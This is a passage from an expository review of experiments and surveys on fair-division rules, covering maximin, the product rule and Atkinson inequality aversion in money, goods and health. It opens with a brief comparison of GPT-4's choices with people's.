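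Moore and colleagues call this an important misalignment between models and people. The contrast is clear in the area and combined conditions, but it may be due more to different aids than to different values, because the people looked at pictures while the models read sums. With no aid, GPT-4 chose the shared option 40 per cent of the time and people 42 per cent. They report that people did significantly better than chance and GPT-4 did not, but the human figure is based on 132 responses and GPT-4's on 40. On the random scenarios, GPT-4 did better than chance in every condition.

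The study's other summaries have a different emphasis. *Perceptions of Compromise*, a conference version, concludes that both people and capable models prefer the contractualist approach. The abstract for a 2024 workshop repeats that conclusion and adds that Moore and colleagues found marked differences between models of different sizes. All three summaries are compatible with the table, since the models match people's preference in one half of it but not in the other. The models all date from early 2024 or before, and newer ones have been tested separately.

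### How often the sum and the product disagree

Among all the possible focused scenarios, Moore and colleagues counted a disagreement in 162 out of 19,657, or 0.8 per cent. In the random set the figure was 17 per cent. To see how often the choice of rule would matter outside their own scenarios, they applied both rules to three existing datasets:

| Dataset | What stood in for the groups | Disagreements | Share |
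|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | Values for and against an action | 1,521 of 98,694 | 1.5% |
| NLPositionality | Demographic groups rating behaviour | 3 of 291 | 1.0% |
| Moral Machine | Countries, weighted by population | 89 of 12,600 | 0.7% |

These shares are small, though an automated system that made millions of decisions would still encounter many such cases. Moore and colleagues call the figures ballpark estimates because they depend heavily on the form of the numbers. None of the datasets recorded utilities for shared options, so the researchers had to convert each one. For Value Kaleidoscope, a project that lists the values bearing on an everyday dilemma, they treated each value as a group, its relevance as the group's size, and its degree of support as the group's utility.

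One of their examples concerns Owen, who wants to send flowers to his friend Jake's girlfriend in Jake's name to patch up the relationship. They report that the sum comes out against the plan and the product in favor of it. With the rounded numbers they print, however, the product also comes out against it, by about 3.1 to 2.7 in logarithms. The estimates are therefore only a rough guide to how often a real system would have to choose between the rules. Decisions in which the people affected had rated the same options on the same scale, with a stated meaning for zero, would provide a better guide.

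## Experiments with real money and a disinterested decider

In the study by Gates and colleagues, participants made hypothetical choices about drinks for hotel guests. Economists have studied similar choices with real money, usually by letting one member of a group of three choose payments for everybody while her own payment stays the same. She isn't quite a third-party decider, because she is also one of the recipients and can end up with more or less money than the other two.

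### Three people and one fixed payment

*Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004) reports the standard experiments of this kind. In them, 586 first-year economics and business students in Berlin each chose one of three sets of payments in German marks. A mark was worth about half a dollar. Except in two control groups, every student chose as "person 2" before a draw decided which member of each group of three would really have that role, and only that member's choice counted.

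The table shows six of the games, with 30 students in each. The decider's own payment is in bold, and option A always has the largest total.

| Game | Option A | Option B | Option C | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fx | (17, **10**, 9) | (18, **10**, 5) | (19, **10**, 1) | 87% | 7% | 7% |
| Ex | (21, **12**, 3) | (17, **12**, 4) | (13, **12**, 5) | 40% | 17% | 43% |
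| Ey | (21, **9**, 3) | (17, **9**, 4) | (13, **9**, 5) | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| R | (11, **12**, 2) | (8, **12**, 3) | (5, **12**, 4) | 27% | 20% | 53% |
| P | (14, **4**, 5) | (11, **4**, 6) | (8, **4**, 7) | 60% | 7% | 33% |
| N | (16, **8**, 5) | (13, **8**, 3) | (10, **8**, 1) | 70% | 27% | 3% |

In game Fx, option A gives both the highest total and the most to the poorest person, and nearly everyone chose it. In game Ex, these two aims conflict, and the students split almost evenly between them. An earlier pair of games with smaller differences, each played by 68 students, gave similar results.

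Game N is a hard test for Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which predicts option C because it brings the richest person closest to the decider. But C is worse than A for both other people, and only one student in 30 chose it. Eight chose B, which is also worse than A for both. Engelmann and Strobel point out that people who repeat a choice between lotteries contradict themselves nearly as often, so some of these eight may have made a mistake.

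Quasi-maximin fits most of the results in the table. In R, the person in the middle loses three marks for each extra mark the poorest person gets, so C ranks highest if the weight λ on the lowest payment is above 2/3. In Ex and Ey the loss is four marks, and λ must be above 3/4. More students chose C in R, as the model predicts if λ varies from person to person. However, one of the earlier games needed a λ of only 0.4, and just 37 per cent chose the option that was best for the poorest person, so the share choosing that option does not rise steadily as the required λ falls.

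The product rule predicts these choices poorly, although it did well on the health proposals of Moore and colleagues. Applied to these payments, it picks option B in R, Ex and Ey. Across the three games, 40 of the 90 students chose C, 32 chose A and only 18 chose B. Counting the recipients' other money could improve the rule's predictions, since adding 100 marks to everybody makes it pick A, but that doesn't explain the 40 who chose C. The students look more like two camps than one group with moderate views.

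Game P is hard to interpret because several motives could lead to a choice of C. The decider is the poorest person and gets 4 whatever she does, so Engelmann and Strobel treat maximin as irrelevant and read a choice of C as inequality aversion or a wish to come out ahead. But leximin, the tie-breaking version of maximin that Chen and Hooker call leximax, also picks C, because the second-lowest payment is highest there. Plain maximin also picks C if the decider leaves herself out and compares only the others' payments, which are (14, 5), (11, 6) and (8, 7). The third of students who chose C may therefore have cared about the poorer of the two others, not about gaps between payments.

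### What the regression estimates mean

Engelmann and Strobel pooled the data from their games and fitted a softmax model, which economists call a conditional logit, that scores each option by a weighted sum of five features. One feature comes from Bolton and Ockenfels's theory that people want their own share of the total to be as close as possible to an equal share. The table gives odds ratios, the factors by which the odds of choosing an option are multiplied when a feature rises by one unit, with *p*-values in brackets.

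| Feature | Full model | Without the lowest payment |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1.11 (0.026) | 1.29 (<0.001) |
| Lowest payment | 1.49 (<0.001) | – |
| Decider's own payment | 1.37 (0.150) | 1.03 (0.862) |
| Smaller gaps to the decider | 1.01 (0.937) | 1.35 (<0.001) |
| Decider's share closer to a third | 0.95 (0.078) | 0.90 (<0.001) |

An extra mark for the poorest person raises both the total and the lowest payment, so it multiplies the odds by about 1.11 × 1.49, or 1.65. An extra mark for someone richer multiplies them by 1.11. If we ignore the other features, this corresponds to a λ of about 0.8.

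The right-hand column shows the results when a study omits a rule. Small gaps seem to matter a great deal when the model leaves out the lowest payment, but their effect disappears once it is included. In these games, an option that helps the poorest person usually also brings her payment closer to the decider's, so concern for the poorest looks like inequality aversion if the model omits the lowest payment.

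Fehr, Naef and Schmidt, whose criticism the next part describes, object that the result depends on an arbitrary decision. The total, the decider's own payment, the gap to richer people and the gap to poorer people are linearly dependent, so any one of them can be calculated from the other three. The model therefore can't estimate all four, and which of them look significant depends on which one the analyst drops. For example, dropping the gap to poorer people makes the total insignificant. This is a good reason to distrust the estimate for the total. It doesn't affect the estimate for the lowest payment, because all these versions of the model make identical predictions and differ only in how much of the effect they assign to each of the four dependent features.

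Another objection is that each student made only one choice, so the model describes an average person and can hide a minority who care about gaps.

### Economists and everybody else

Economics students may have chosen the largest total because they were economics students. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, tested this by repeating games Ey and P in Munich and Zurich. (They published the work as a comment in 2006.) Their deciders were paid and knew their role in advance. The non-economists included students of law, medicine and the social sciences, along with 62 bank and finance employees who had not been to college. Adding up the samples gives these figures:

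| Game | Deciders | Number | Largest total (A) | Middle (B) | Most equal (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ey | Economics and business students | 167 | 62% | 13% | 26% |
| Ey | Others | 245 | 34% | 15% | 51% |
| P | Economics and business students | 167 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| P | Others | 281 | 29% | 18% | 53% |

The majority choice differs between the two groups. In a regression on all the data, economists were about 25 percentage points less likely to choose C, and women were about 10 points more likely. People on the political right were as likely to choose C as people on the left.

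Engelmann and Strobel published a reply and returned to the dispute in a survey, *Preferences over Income Distributions* (2007). They note that their own students had attended only two or three weeks of lectures, so training can hardly explain the result, although people who care about efficiency may be more likely to study economics. They add that Charness and Rabin found strong support for quasi-maximin in sessions at Berkeley that included no economics students. They also describe a study by Kamas and Preston in which 38 per cent of women but only 10 per cent of men were consistently inequality averse, and gender accounted for most of the differences between fields of study. Gender can't fully explain the gap in Munich and Zurich, because the gap remained when Fehr and colleagues controlled for it.

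The non-economists better represent what people in general think, and their concern for the total is clearly weaker than it appeared in the Berlin games. It is less clear that they dislike inequality as such, because C is also the maximin choice in Ey, and in P if the decider leaves herself out. The trade-off in P, three for one, is the same as in the choice between drinks 3 and 2. About half of the non-economists accepted it in money, so the preference for the worst-off looks less one-sided here than in the drink experiments.

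Quasi-maximin fits people's choices poorly in larger groups. The survey describes four-person games by Cox and Sadiraj in which raising the lowest payment or the total meant a much lower payment for the second-poorest person, and only a small minority followed the formula. Engelmann and Strobel found something similar in five-person games. People seem to give some priority to everyone near the bottom, as the Atkinson family does, and not just to the poorest person.

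In another experiment in the survey, Dela Cruz-Doña and Martina asked groups in the Philippines to agree, behind a veil of ignorance, on a principle for distributing income. All 62 groups that were required to reach unanimity chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. In similar studies elsewhere, 70 to 80 per cent of groups chose the same principle.

### Equal bundles

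None of the Berlin games offered a perfectly equal option. Herreiner and Puppe (2007), in *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, gave one to 267 students in Bonn, in an unpaid questionnaire about dividing items among two or three people. In most of the problems, the students acted as impartial arbiters and proposed the division they thought fairest. They could throw items away. In problem 6, three people valued four items like this:

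| | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 48 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| Person 2 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 1 | 45 | 52 |

The most popular proposal gave D to person 1, A and B to person 2, and C to person 3, which was worth 45 to each of them. About 33 per cent of the students chose it. Another 28 per cent chose a division with values of (48, 60, 52), which is better for all three people. Herreiner and Puppe call the difference significant, but it is roughly 87 students against 75, which could easily be chance. The popularity of the equal division is notable because everybody could have had more.

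This may be partly because the students had to build the divisions themselves. There are 256 ways to hand out or discard four items, and finding (48, 60, 52) requires adding up bundles. Someone who noticed the two 45s in the table and then saw that 25 and 20 make another 45 might have stopped looking. A further 18 per cent proposed (48, 40, 52), which gives each person their favourite item and discards B. Adding B to person 2's bundle turns this into (48, 60, 52). Some of these students may have discarded B on purpose, since giving it to person 2 puts that person ahead of the others, but some may just have stopped once everyone had their favourite item.

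Difficult arithmetic can't explain the choices in problem 1, which had only two people and three items. 70 per cent of deciders threw away an item worth 5 to either person, leaving them with (49, 48), while 23 per cent gave it to the second person for (49, 53). For four problems, the next table shows how large α, the weight on the average gap, must be before the total-minus-gaps rule prefers the more equal division.

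| Problem | More equal | Nobody worse off, somebody better off | α needed | Chose more equal | Chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (49, 48) | (49, 53) | 0.63 | 70% | 23% |
| 4 | (32, 33, 32) | (39, 33, 32) | 0.64 | 64% | about 10%, whoever got the extra item |
| 6 | (45, 45, 45) | (48, 60, 52) | 0.76 | 33% | 28% |
| 5 | (45, 45, 45) | (52, 48, 51) | 0.86 | 9% | 50% |

People chose less equal divisions as the price of equality rose, which is consistent with a limited dislike of gaps. Every α in the table is above 1/2, where the rule can violate the Pareto principle, and these students often violated it.

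Problem 5 may exaggerate the pattern. It had six items, but giving each item to the person who valued it most produced (52, 48, 51). The same method in problem 6 produces (48, 20, 97), which few students wanted. Herreiner and Puppe report that students mostly explained their answers by describing a procedure, nearly always giving each person their favourite item. If students did choose this way, some of the differences between problems reflect the totals that a simple procedure produces. Showing students the finished totals, as Gates and colleagues did in their third experiment, would test whether students wanted those totals or were following a procedure. Researchers have instead reused the problems to test language models.

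In the questionnaire, law students were more likely than economics students to choose divisions that could not be improved for one person without hurting another, which is the opposite of what the Munich results would suggest. In problem 6, 50 per cent of the law students who chose one of the three leading proposals picked (48, 60, 52), against 32 per cent of the economics students. However, the task was different from the one in Munich, and the word "fairest" may have pushed everybody towards equality.

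### Reading a parameter from a budget

A choice from a short menu shows only which side of a threshold somebody is on. Budgets reveal more. Suppose a decider has £12 to spend on two strangers, and each pound that A receives costs £2 while each pound that B receives costs £1. If she treats them alike and follows a rule from the Atkinson family, her choice depends on ε:

| ε | A receives | B receives | Together |
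|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maxsum) | £0 | £12 | £12 |
| 0.5 | £2 | £8 | £10 |
| 1 (product rule) | £3 | £6 | £9 |
| 2 | £3.51 | £4.97 | £8.49 |
| ∞ (maximin) | £4 | £4 | £8 |

In general, the ratio of B's payment to A's is 2<sup>1/ε</sup>, so one careful choice would be enough to calculate ε. Because people don't choose that carefully, experimenters collect many choices at different prices.

Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, used budgets of this kind, with the decider as one of the recipients. One version had two other recipients, so the same participant made trade-offs between herself and the others and between the two others. The model first combines the others' payments using one value of ε, then combines the result with the decider's own payment using another.

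People differed widely. According to the abstract of the working paper *Distinguishing Social Preferences from Preferences for Altruism*, both parameters ranged from utilitarian (maxsum) to Rawlsian (maximin). But people who favored equality between themselves and others also tended to favor it between others. According to Engelmann and Strobel's survey, only one of the 65 participants in the three-person version was a pure maximin chooser, and a clear majority put more emphasis on the total than on reducing inequality, including between the two others. This pattern is closer to the Berlin results than to those of Fehr and colleagues.

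The two parameters can differ even though they are correlated. Robson and Bone (2018), in *Giving to Varying Numbers of Others*, estimated both from the choices of 83 people in York, who divided budgets of up to £140 among two, three or four players. In Atkinson terms, the pooled estimate was 0.91 for trade-offs between others, close to the product rule, and 7.7 for trade-offs between self and others, close to maximin. When they added parameters for group size and for a minimum payment, the estimate between others stayed at 0.91, but the estimate between self and others fell to 0.4.

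The value of 7.7 is therefore unreliable. A decider who keeps a lot of money may be selfish or may want to secure a minimum for herself, and it is hard to separate these motives from her attitude to inequality. Estimates from trade-offs between other people avoid this problem and were much more stable, which is encouraging for models of disinterested choice. Still, 0.91 is a pooled average. When Robson and Bone fitted a simpler model with a single ε to each person who was not completely selfish, 22 per cent leaned towards the total, 18 per cent were close to maximin and most of the others were between the product rule and maximin.

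### Earned claims

In all these experiments the money was a windfall, and nobody had a better claim to it than anyone else. People behave differently when somebody has earned the money. In the ordinary dictator game, about a third of deciders give nothing. Engelmann and Strobel's survey describes an experiment by Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren in which deciders earned the money in a quiz and then chose in complete anonymity, and between 92 and 97 per cent gave nothing. Anonymity explains some of the difference, since it roughly halves giving on its own.

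Those deciders were keeping their own earnings, so the experiment can't separate respect for earned claims from selfishness. Economists therefore use *spectators*, third-party deciders who choose how to divide real pay between two workers. A spectator's choice depends on how the inequality arose, and no rule that looks only at the final payments can represent that. A model needs an extra input, the amount *m<sub>i</sub>* that the spectator thinks each worker should get, for example in this form:

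$$S = -\sum_i (x_i - m_i)^2$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is what worker *i* is paid. Suppose worker A starts with $6 and worker B with nothing. Three common views of fairness imply different values of *m*:

| View | If A won a lottery | If A produced more |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Split equally | Split equally |
| Meritocratic | Split equally | A gets more |
| Libertarian | Leave A with $6 | Leave A with $6 |

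An experimenter can estimate how common each view is by showing one random group of spectators an inequality caused by a lottery and another group an inequality caused by a difference in output. If 30 per cent of the first group leave the lottery winnings alone and 20 per cent of the second split the earned money equally, the estimate is 30 per cent libertarians, 20 per cent egalitarians and, provided that everybody holds one of the three views, 50 per cent meritocrats.

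The same design can measure concern for the total by making redistribution costly. If B gains $1 for every $2 taken from A, the only equal division is $2 each, and a third of the money is lost. Under quasi-maximin, a spectator should choose the equal division only if λ is above 1/2. *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, 2020) compared American and Norwegian spectators with this design. The Americans accepted more inequality and had different views of what was fair, but they cared about the total as much as the Norwegians did. In both countries, the source of the inequality mattered more to spectators than the cost of removing it.

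This limits how far a rule fitted to drinks or windfalls can be extended. If half of a class raised the money for a field trip, many people would probably give that half more say over where the class goes, even if the utilities were unchanged.

### What payment adds and what money leaves out

Paying people usually makes them choose more carefully because mistakes cost them money. A decider whose own payment is fixed lacks that incentive, but real money still gives her choice real consequences for the other recipients. Engelmann and Strobel also tested whether people would stand by their choices when doing so cost them money. In a variant of game N, option A paid the decider 7 marks and option C paid her 9, yet 23 of the 30 students still chose A, which was much better for the other two people.

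When the money is real, a participant who picks the largest total also takes the most from the experimenter, and may want to do so. A preference for large totals may therefore reflect this motive rather than concern for the recipients. Harrison and Johnson tested this explanation by sending whatever the participants did not receive to a charity. Deciders then gave less to other participants, as the explanation predicts, but several other results did not fit it.

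Payments are easy to compare between people, but a mark is not a unit of wellbeing. In an experiment by Brañas-Garza, deciders who were told that the recipients were poor gave them 62 per cent of a hypothetical sum, and 82 per cent if it would arrive as medicine. The number of euros was the same, so a model that used only the amounts would miss the difference. (Paying out the medicine donations for real changed little.)

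Paying participants cash for the goods they receive also removes some of the differences between those goods. In a paid companion study, Herreiner and Puppe acknowledge that their goods could be seen as just a way of presenting sums of money, since participants ended up with cash. A person might envy someone else's item during the experiment, but not after both have been paid the same amount. A shared dinner or a field trip is never converted into cash, so its value to each person has to be inferred from ratings or choices, which are hard to compare between people.

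Rules that score only final payments can also miss a concern for fair chances. Karni, Salmon and Sopher let deciders set the probability that each of three people would win a single $15 prize. Every possible result was equally unequal, with the same total and the same lowest payment, so all these rules gave every choice the same score. Many deciders still preferred to make the chances more equal. A model could capture this by scoring each person's expected payment, but it would then treat a fair lottery for the prize as no worse than giving everybody $5.

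## Surveys on need, health and the number of people helped

Researchers use hypothetical questions to study trade-offs involving years of life or relief from an illness, because laboratory payments can't replace either. The answers depend heavily on what the numbers in the question measure. For example, people insist on equal shares much less when the numbers represent how much two people like fruit than when the same numbers represent amounts of a vitamin.

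### The same numbers as needs and as tastes

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between two men, Jones and Smith. In one version, the men wanted the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body got 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado, while Smith's got 50 milligrams from either. The other version used the same numbers to describe the men's tastes. Jones would pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and detested avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either.

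| Jones gets | Smith gets | Value to Jones | Value to Smith | Total | Chosen, needs | Chosen, tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 8% | 9% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600 | 900 | 1,500 | 0% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 82% | 28% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 900 | 750 | 1,650 | 8% | 24% |
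| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200 | 600 | 1,800 | 2% | 35% |

Of the 163 people who saw the needs version, 82 per cent chose the maximin division, which gives both men 800 milligrams. Only 2 per cent chose the last division, which has the largest total and the largest product (720,000, against 640,000 for maximin), and this counts against both maxsum and the product rule. Among the 122 people who saw the tastes version, maximin fell to 28 per cent and maxsum became the most popular choice.

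No formula that takes only these numbers as input can give both answers. A model could label each case as "need" or "taste" and use a different rule for each, but Yaari and Bar-Hillel doubt that real cases can be labelled so neatly. They mention a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials. He might need the materials or just have a taste for them. Most people's utilities are a mixture of the two.

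Most people in the experiments by Gates and colleagues followed maximin, even though hotel guests' drinks are surely a matter of taste. One difference from the fruit problem is that the guests shared a drink, whereas the fruit had to be divided, and maximin gives four grapefruit to a man who likes them half as much as Jones does. The drinks also came with ratings of enjoyment, while the tastes version of the fruit problem used prices, which may make people think of a market.

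### How much the worse-off person may cost

Yaari and Bar-Hillel also varied how well Smith's body absorbed the vitamin and asked a new group of people each time. This is close to the study of gradually rising trade-offs that Gates and colleagues later proposed.

| Smith's vitamin per fruit | People asked | Maximin division gives each man | Largest total gives Jones and Smith | Chose maximin | λ needed |
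|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg | 163 | 800 mg | 1,200 and 600 mg | 82% | 0.50 |
| 20 mg | 146 | 400 mg | 1,200 and 240 mg | 82% | 0.80 |
| 9.1 mg | 52 | 200 mg | 1,200 and 109 mg | 38% | 0.91 |

The last column gives the quasi-maximin weight above which the rule selects the maximin division. In the third version, Jones loses 100 milligrams and Smith gains 9.1 for each grapefruit that moves from Jones to Smith, so the rule selects maximin only if a milligram for Jones counts less than 0.091 times as much as a milligram for Smith. Many people seem to stop favoring maximin at some point between Jones losing five milligrams for each one Smith gains and Jones losing eleven. Yaari and Bar-Hillel point out that under maximin Jones's share keeps shrinking as Smith's metabolism gets worse, although nothing about Jones has changed.

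But quasi-maximin predicts that once people gave up on maximin, they would switch straight to the largest total, and only 12 per cent did. More people (27 per cent) split the grapefruit equally and gave Smith all the avocados, and another 17 per cent split everything equally, including the avocados that were useless to Jones.

In the Atkinson family, the in-between division is best for any ε from about 1.6 to 4.4. But people with an ε in that range should already have rejected maximin in the second version, where choosing it takes an ε above about 7. In the third version, 45 per cent chose a division that fits an ε below 4.4, but in the second only 14 per cent chose one that fits an ε below 7. The menus differed and the third group was small, so this isn't a precise test. Still, it suggests that people limit how much they will ask of Jones, and a constant ε doesn't include such a limit.

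When the numbers described tastes, lowering the price Smith was willing to pay to 20 cents a pound reduced the share of respondents choosing maximin from 28 to 6 per cent and raised the share choosing maxsum from 35 to 47 per cent. Respondents had compensated Smith for a poor metabolism, but few wanted to compensate him for liking fruit less.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel gave the first needs question to economists and graduate students in the United States and Israel, who answered almost exactly as the main sample did. In the Berlin and Munich games, by contrast, economists disagreed with everyone else.

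Later work on similar questions raises doubts about how well people understand them. Hurley, Cuff and colleagues (2011), in *Judgments Regarding the Fair Division of Goods*, described five principles of division to different respondents in numbers, in words, or in both. In a working paper on the same subject, Hurley, Buckley and colleagues report that people given both descriptions made choices similar to those of people given only numbers, and different from those of people given only words. This is consistent with people not seeing which numbers go with which principle. Someone who endorses "help the worst-off" in words may not recognise it in a table. The researchers also found that people gave more weight to benefit when judging the fair division of pills than when judging that of apples, even though both produced health benefits.

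### From an answer about health to a parameter

Health economists want a number for how much the public cares about unequal health, because a treatment that adds the most years in total may add them mainly to people who already live longest. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, estimated one from an online survey. The poorest fifth of people in England started with an expected 62 years in full health and the richest fifth with 74. Respondents made seven choices between two programmes for the government:

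| | Poorest fifth | Richest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Programme A | +3 years | +7 years |
| Programme B | +8 years, then 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 | +3 years |

Suppose a respondent prefers B when it gives the poorest fifth 4 years or more, and prefers A when B gives them only 3. Robson and colleagues place her switching point halfway, at 3.5 years. They take her to be indifferent between A, which leads to (65, 81), and a version of B that leads to (65.5, 77), and look for the Atkinson parameter ε that makes these equally good:

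$$65^{1-\varepsilon} + 81^{1-\varepsilon} = 65.5^{1-\varepsilon} + 77^{1-\varepsilon}$$

A computer finds the answer by trying values. The next table shows the search in terms of the power mean, the equal number of healthy years that would be just as good as each outcome:

| ε | Programme A | Programme B at 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.00 | 71.25 |
| 5 | 70.88 | 70.11 |
| 10.95 | 68.95 | 68.95 |
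| 15 | 68.08 | 68.34 |
| ∞ | 65.00 | 65.50 |

The two programmes score equally when ε = 10.95, so that is the respondent's value of ε. It was also the median among the 244 people whose answers Robson and colleagues used. With this value, at the starting levels of health, a small gain for the poorest fifth counts about 7 times as much as the same gain for the richest fifth, since (74/62)<sup>10.95</sup> ≈ 7.

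The median hides a wide spread. These shares are weighted to match the English population:

| Type of answer | Share | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the richest fifth | 16% | Below 0 |
| Maximises total health | 3% | 0 |
| Gives extra weight to the poorest fifth | 51% | 0.79 to 10.95 |
| Cares only about the poorest fifth | 4% | Infinite |
| Prefers a smaller gap even when neither group gains from it | 27% | None |

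Everyone in the last row preferred B when it gave the poorest fifth the same 3 years as A but gave the richest fifth only 3 years instead of 7. The row also includes anyone who still chose B at 2 years, which is worse for both groups. No value of ε can represent these preferences because every rule in the Atkinson family respects the Pareto principle. The Bonn students who threw away items made the same kind of choice. Some respondents may have chosen whichever programme seemed meant for the poor.

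Many others didn't give a usable pattern of answers. In the discussion-paper version, Robson and colleagues report that 462 people took part and that they dropped 58 who finished in less time than the explanatory video lasts or answered "equally good" throughout. Of the remaining 404, 39 per cent gave answers that didn't fit any single switching point. The median stayed the same when Robson and colleagues included some of these people again, which is more reassuring about the median than about how well people understood the task.

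### Why the estimates vary so much

Robson and colleagues report a 95 per cent confidence interval that runs from 10.95 to 10.95. The interval has no width because the menu is coarse, and it doesn't show that the estimate is precise. Someone who is exactly indifferent when B offers 4 years has an ε of 7.43, and someone who is indifferent at 3 years has an infinite ε. A person who switches between the two could have any ε in that range, but the halfway assumption gives them 10.95. The median person kept falling in this category when the respondents were resampled, so the interval never widened.

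Small differences in answers also produce large differences in ε. An earlier English survey by Dolan and Tsuchiya gave a much higher ε of 28.9, but in the choices that Robson and colleagues used, this would mean switching at about 3.02 years instead of 3.5, a difference of about half a year of health. Dolan and Tsuchiya offered half-year steps, which let people express such extreme views. They also interviewed people face to face, which may have made respondents want to look generous, and they didn't use a video designed to make people think slowly. In two Spanish surveys, the median respondent chose the programme for the worse-off every time, so there was no ε to report.

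Estimates for different subjects, such as money and health, are even harder to compare. The estimate of ε is 0.91 for money divided between strangers in York and 10.95 for health, but the weight on the worse-off person depends on the ratio between the two people's outcomes as well as on ε. The health outcomes were close, since 74 is only 1.19 times 62. The hotel manager's drink 3 gives one guest 4 and the other 11. With an ε of 10.95, a small gain for the worse-off guest would count more than 60,000 times as much as the same gain for the other, which few people would accept.

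Part of the difference comes from where zero is. If the survey had counted only healthy years after the age of 50, the starting point would have been 12 years against 24. The same respondent, with the same switching point, would then have an ε of about 3.25. Robson and colleagues also fitted a rule named after the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, which avoids this problem because it depends on differences instead of ratios:

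$$S = -\sum_i e^{-\alpha u_i}$$

Here α is the inequality parameter. Adding the same number of years for everyone leaves the ranking unchanged. The median α was 0.15, which makes a gain for the poorest fifth count 6.2 times as much as one for the richest fifth. The two rules agree closely near the starting point, where the survey asked its questions, but can differ widely elsewhere. Policymakers can therefore more safely use this study's weight of 6 or 7 than either parameter.

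Analysts use such parameters in *distributional cost-effectiveness analysis*, which scores health programmes by who gains as well as how much. Robson and colleagues apply theirs to two ways of reminding people to attend bowel cancer screening on the same budget. A reminder for everybody produces 4,000 quality-adjusted life years per 100,000 people, and one aimed at the most deprived areas produces 3,850. A quality-adjusted life year is a year in full health, or a longer time in poorer health. Adjusting for inequality at ε = 10.95 reverses the order, giving 3,310 for the targeted reminder and 3,260 for the universal one.

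The order changes at ε = 8. In the survey, this corresponds to a switching point of about 3.9 years, so the recommendation would hold for most answers in the median respondent's category. It would not hold under the York estimate for money, so a committee that used that estimate here would send out the wrong reminders.

### Risk to oneself and inequality among others

Concern about unequal outcomes could just be aversion to risk. Harsanyi thought that someone who might turn out to be anybody in a society should treat its inequality exactly like a gamble with her own life. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, tested this by asking the same people about inequality in a society and about gambles with their own lives.

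A sample of 297 people in the UK read descriptions of five people's lives, from one with a beloved job and close family to a lonely one who was physically unable to work. They rated how satisfied each person would be, and the median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10. The participants then considered gambles. In a medical version, they could keep a middling life for certain or take a treatment that would probably improve it but might make it worse. In a policy version, they chose for a whole population between the same middling life for everybody and a policy that would benefit some and harm others. They were told that the policy would affect them too, though they didn't yet know how.

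The first gamble had even odds of a worse outcome. If the participant refused, the odds of harm fell to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, and so on down to one in a million. At the probability *p* where somebody is indifferent,

$$\frac{\text{utility lost if things go badly}}{\text{utility gained if things go well}} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

A person who refuses even odds but accepts 1 in 5 gets an estimated *p* of 0.32, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, and a ratio of 2.2. This was the median ratio for gambles about one's own life. For society, the median person also refused 1 in 5 but accepted 1 in 10, which gives a ratio of 6.1. These medians exclude gambles with a risk of death, where the figure for society was far higher.

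Across all the gambles without death, 79 per cent of people were averse to personal risk and 87 per cent to inequality in society. Cooper and colleagues say that 73 per cent were more averse to inequality than to risk, although the heading in their results table also covers people who were equally averse to both. The two attitudes were positively correlated (0.62), and neither was clearly linked to politics.

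Harsanyi claimed that utilities measured through gambles already include people's caution. Cooper and colleagues measured utilities that way and still found a good deal of aversion to inequality that these utilities didn't account for. Judging by the answers, most people don't see a population in which one person in ten is worse off as equivalent to a one-in-ten risk to themselves.

The gap has other possible explanations. The medical questions always came first, and the policy questions put participants in charge of other people's lives, which may make anyone more careful. The result also contrasts with the veil condition in the drink experiments, where participants became less protective of the worse-off guest. Participants in that condition imagined being one of two guests with a drink at stake, whereas here they imagined being a policymaker, so the role people imagine may matter as much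 as the uncertainty.

Cooper and colleagues then estimated what level of satisfaction, shared by everybody, would be as good as the actual spread in the UK, where the average was 7.45. The median answers about personal risk gave 6.80, and the median answers about society gave 5.69. Averaging people's utility curves instead gave 6.99 and 6.53. People may also treat tiny probabilities as larger than they are, which makes them look more averse than they are. With a standard correction for this, the estimates were 0.30 to 0.74 points below the average, rather than 0.46 to 1.76, so it is much clearer that the shared level is below the average than how far below it is.

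### Small benefits to a great many people

So far each side of the trade-off has had one person on it, or groups of equal size. If a rule adds up utilities, enough small benefits will outweigh any large one. Suppose a doctor can either save one dying person, whose utility is 1 if untreated and 100 if saved, or cure some number of mild headaches, each of which raises a utility from 99 to 100:

| Rule | Headaches needed to outweigh the life |
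|---|---|
| Maxsum | 100 |
| Product rule | 459 |
| Quasi-maximin, λ = 0.8 | 492 |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 9,802 |
| Atkinson, ε = 10.95 | About 750 billion billion |
| Maximin | No number is enough |

A larger ε raises the number of headaches needed to outweigh the more serious harm, but a large enough number still outweighs it. Maximin ignores the number of people affected, so no number of headaches is enough, but it would also save one person from death instead of a thousand people from paraplegia.

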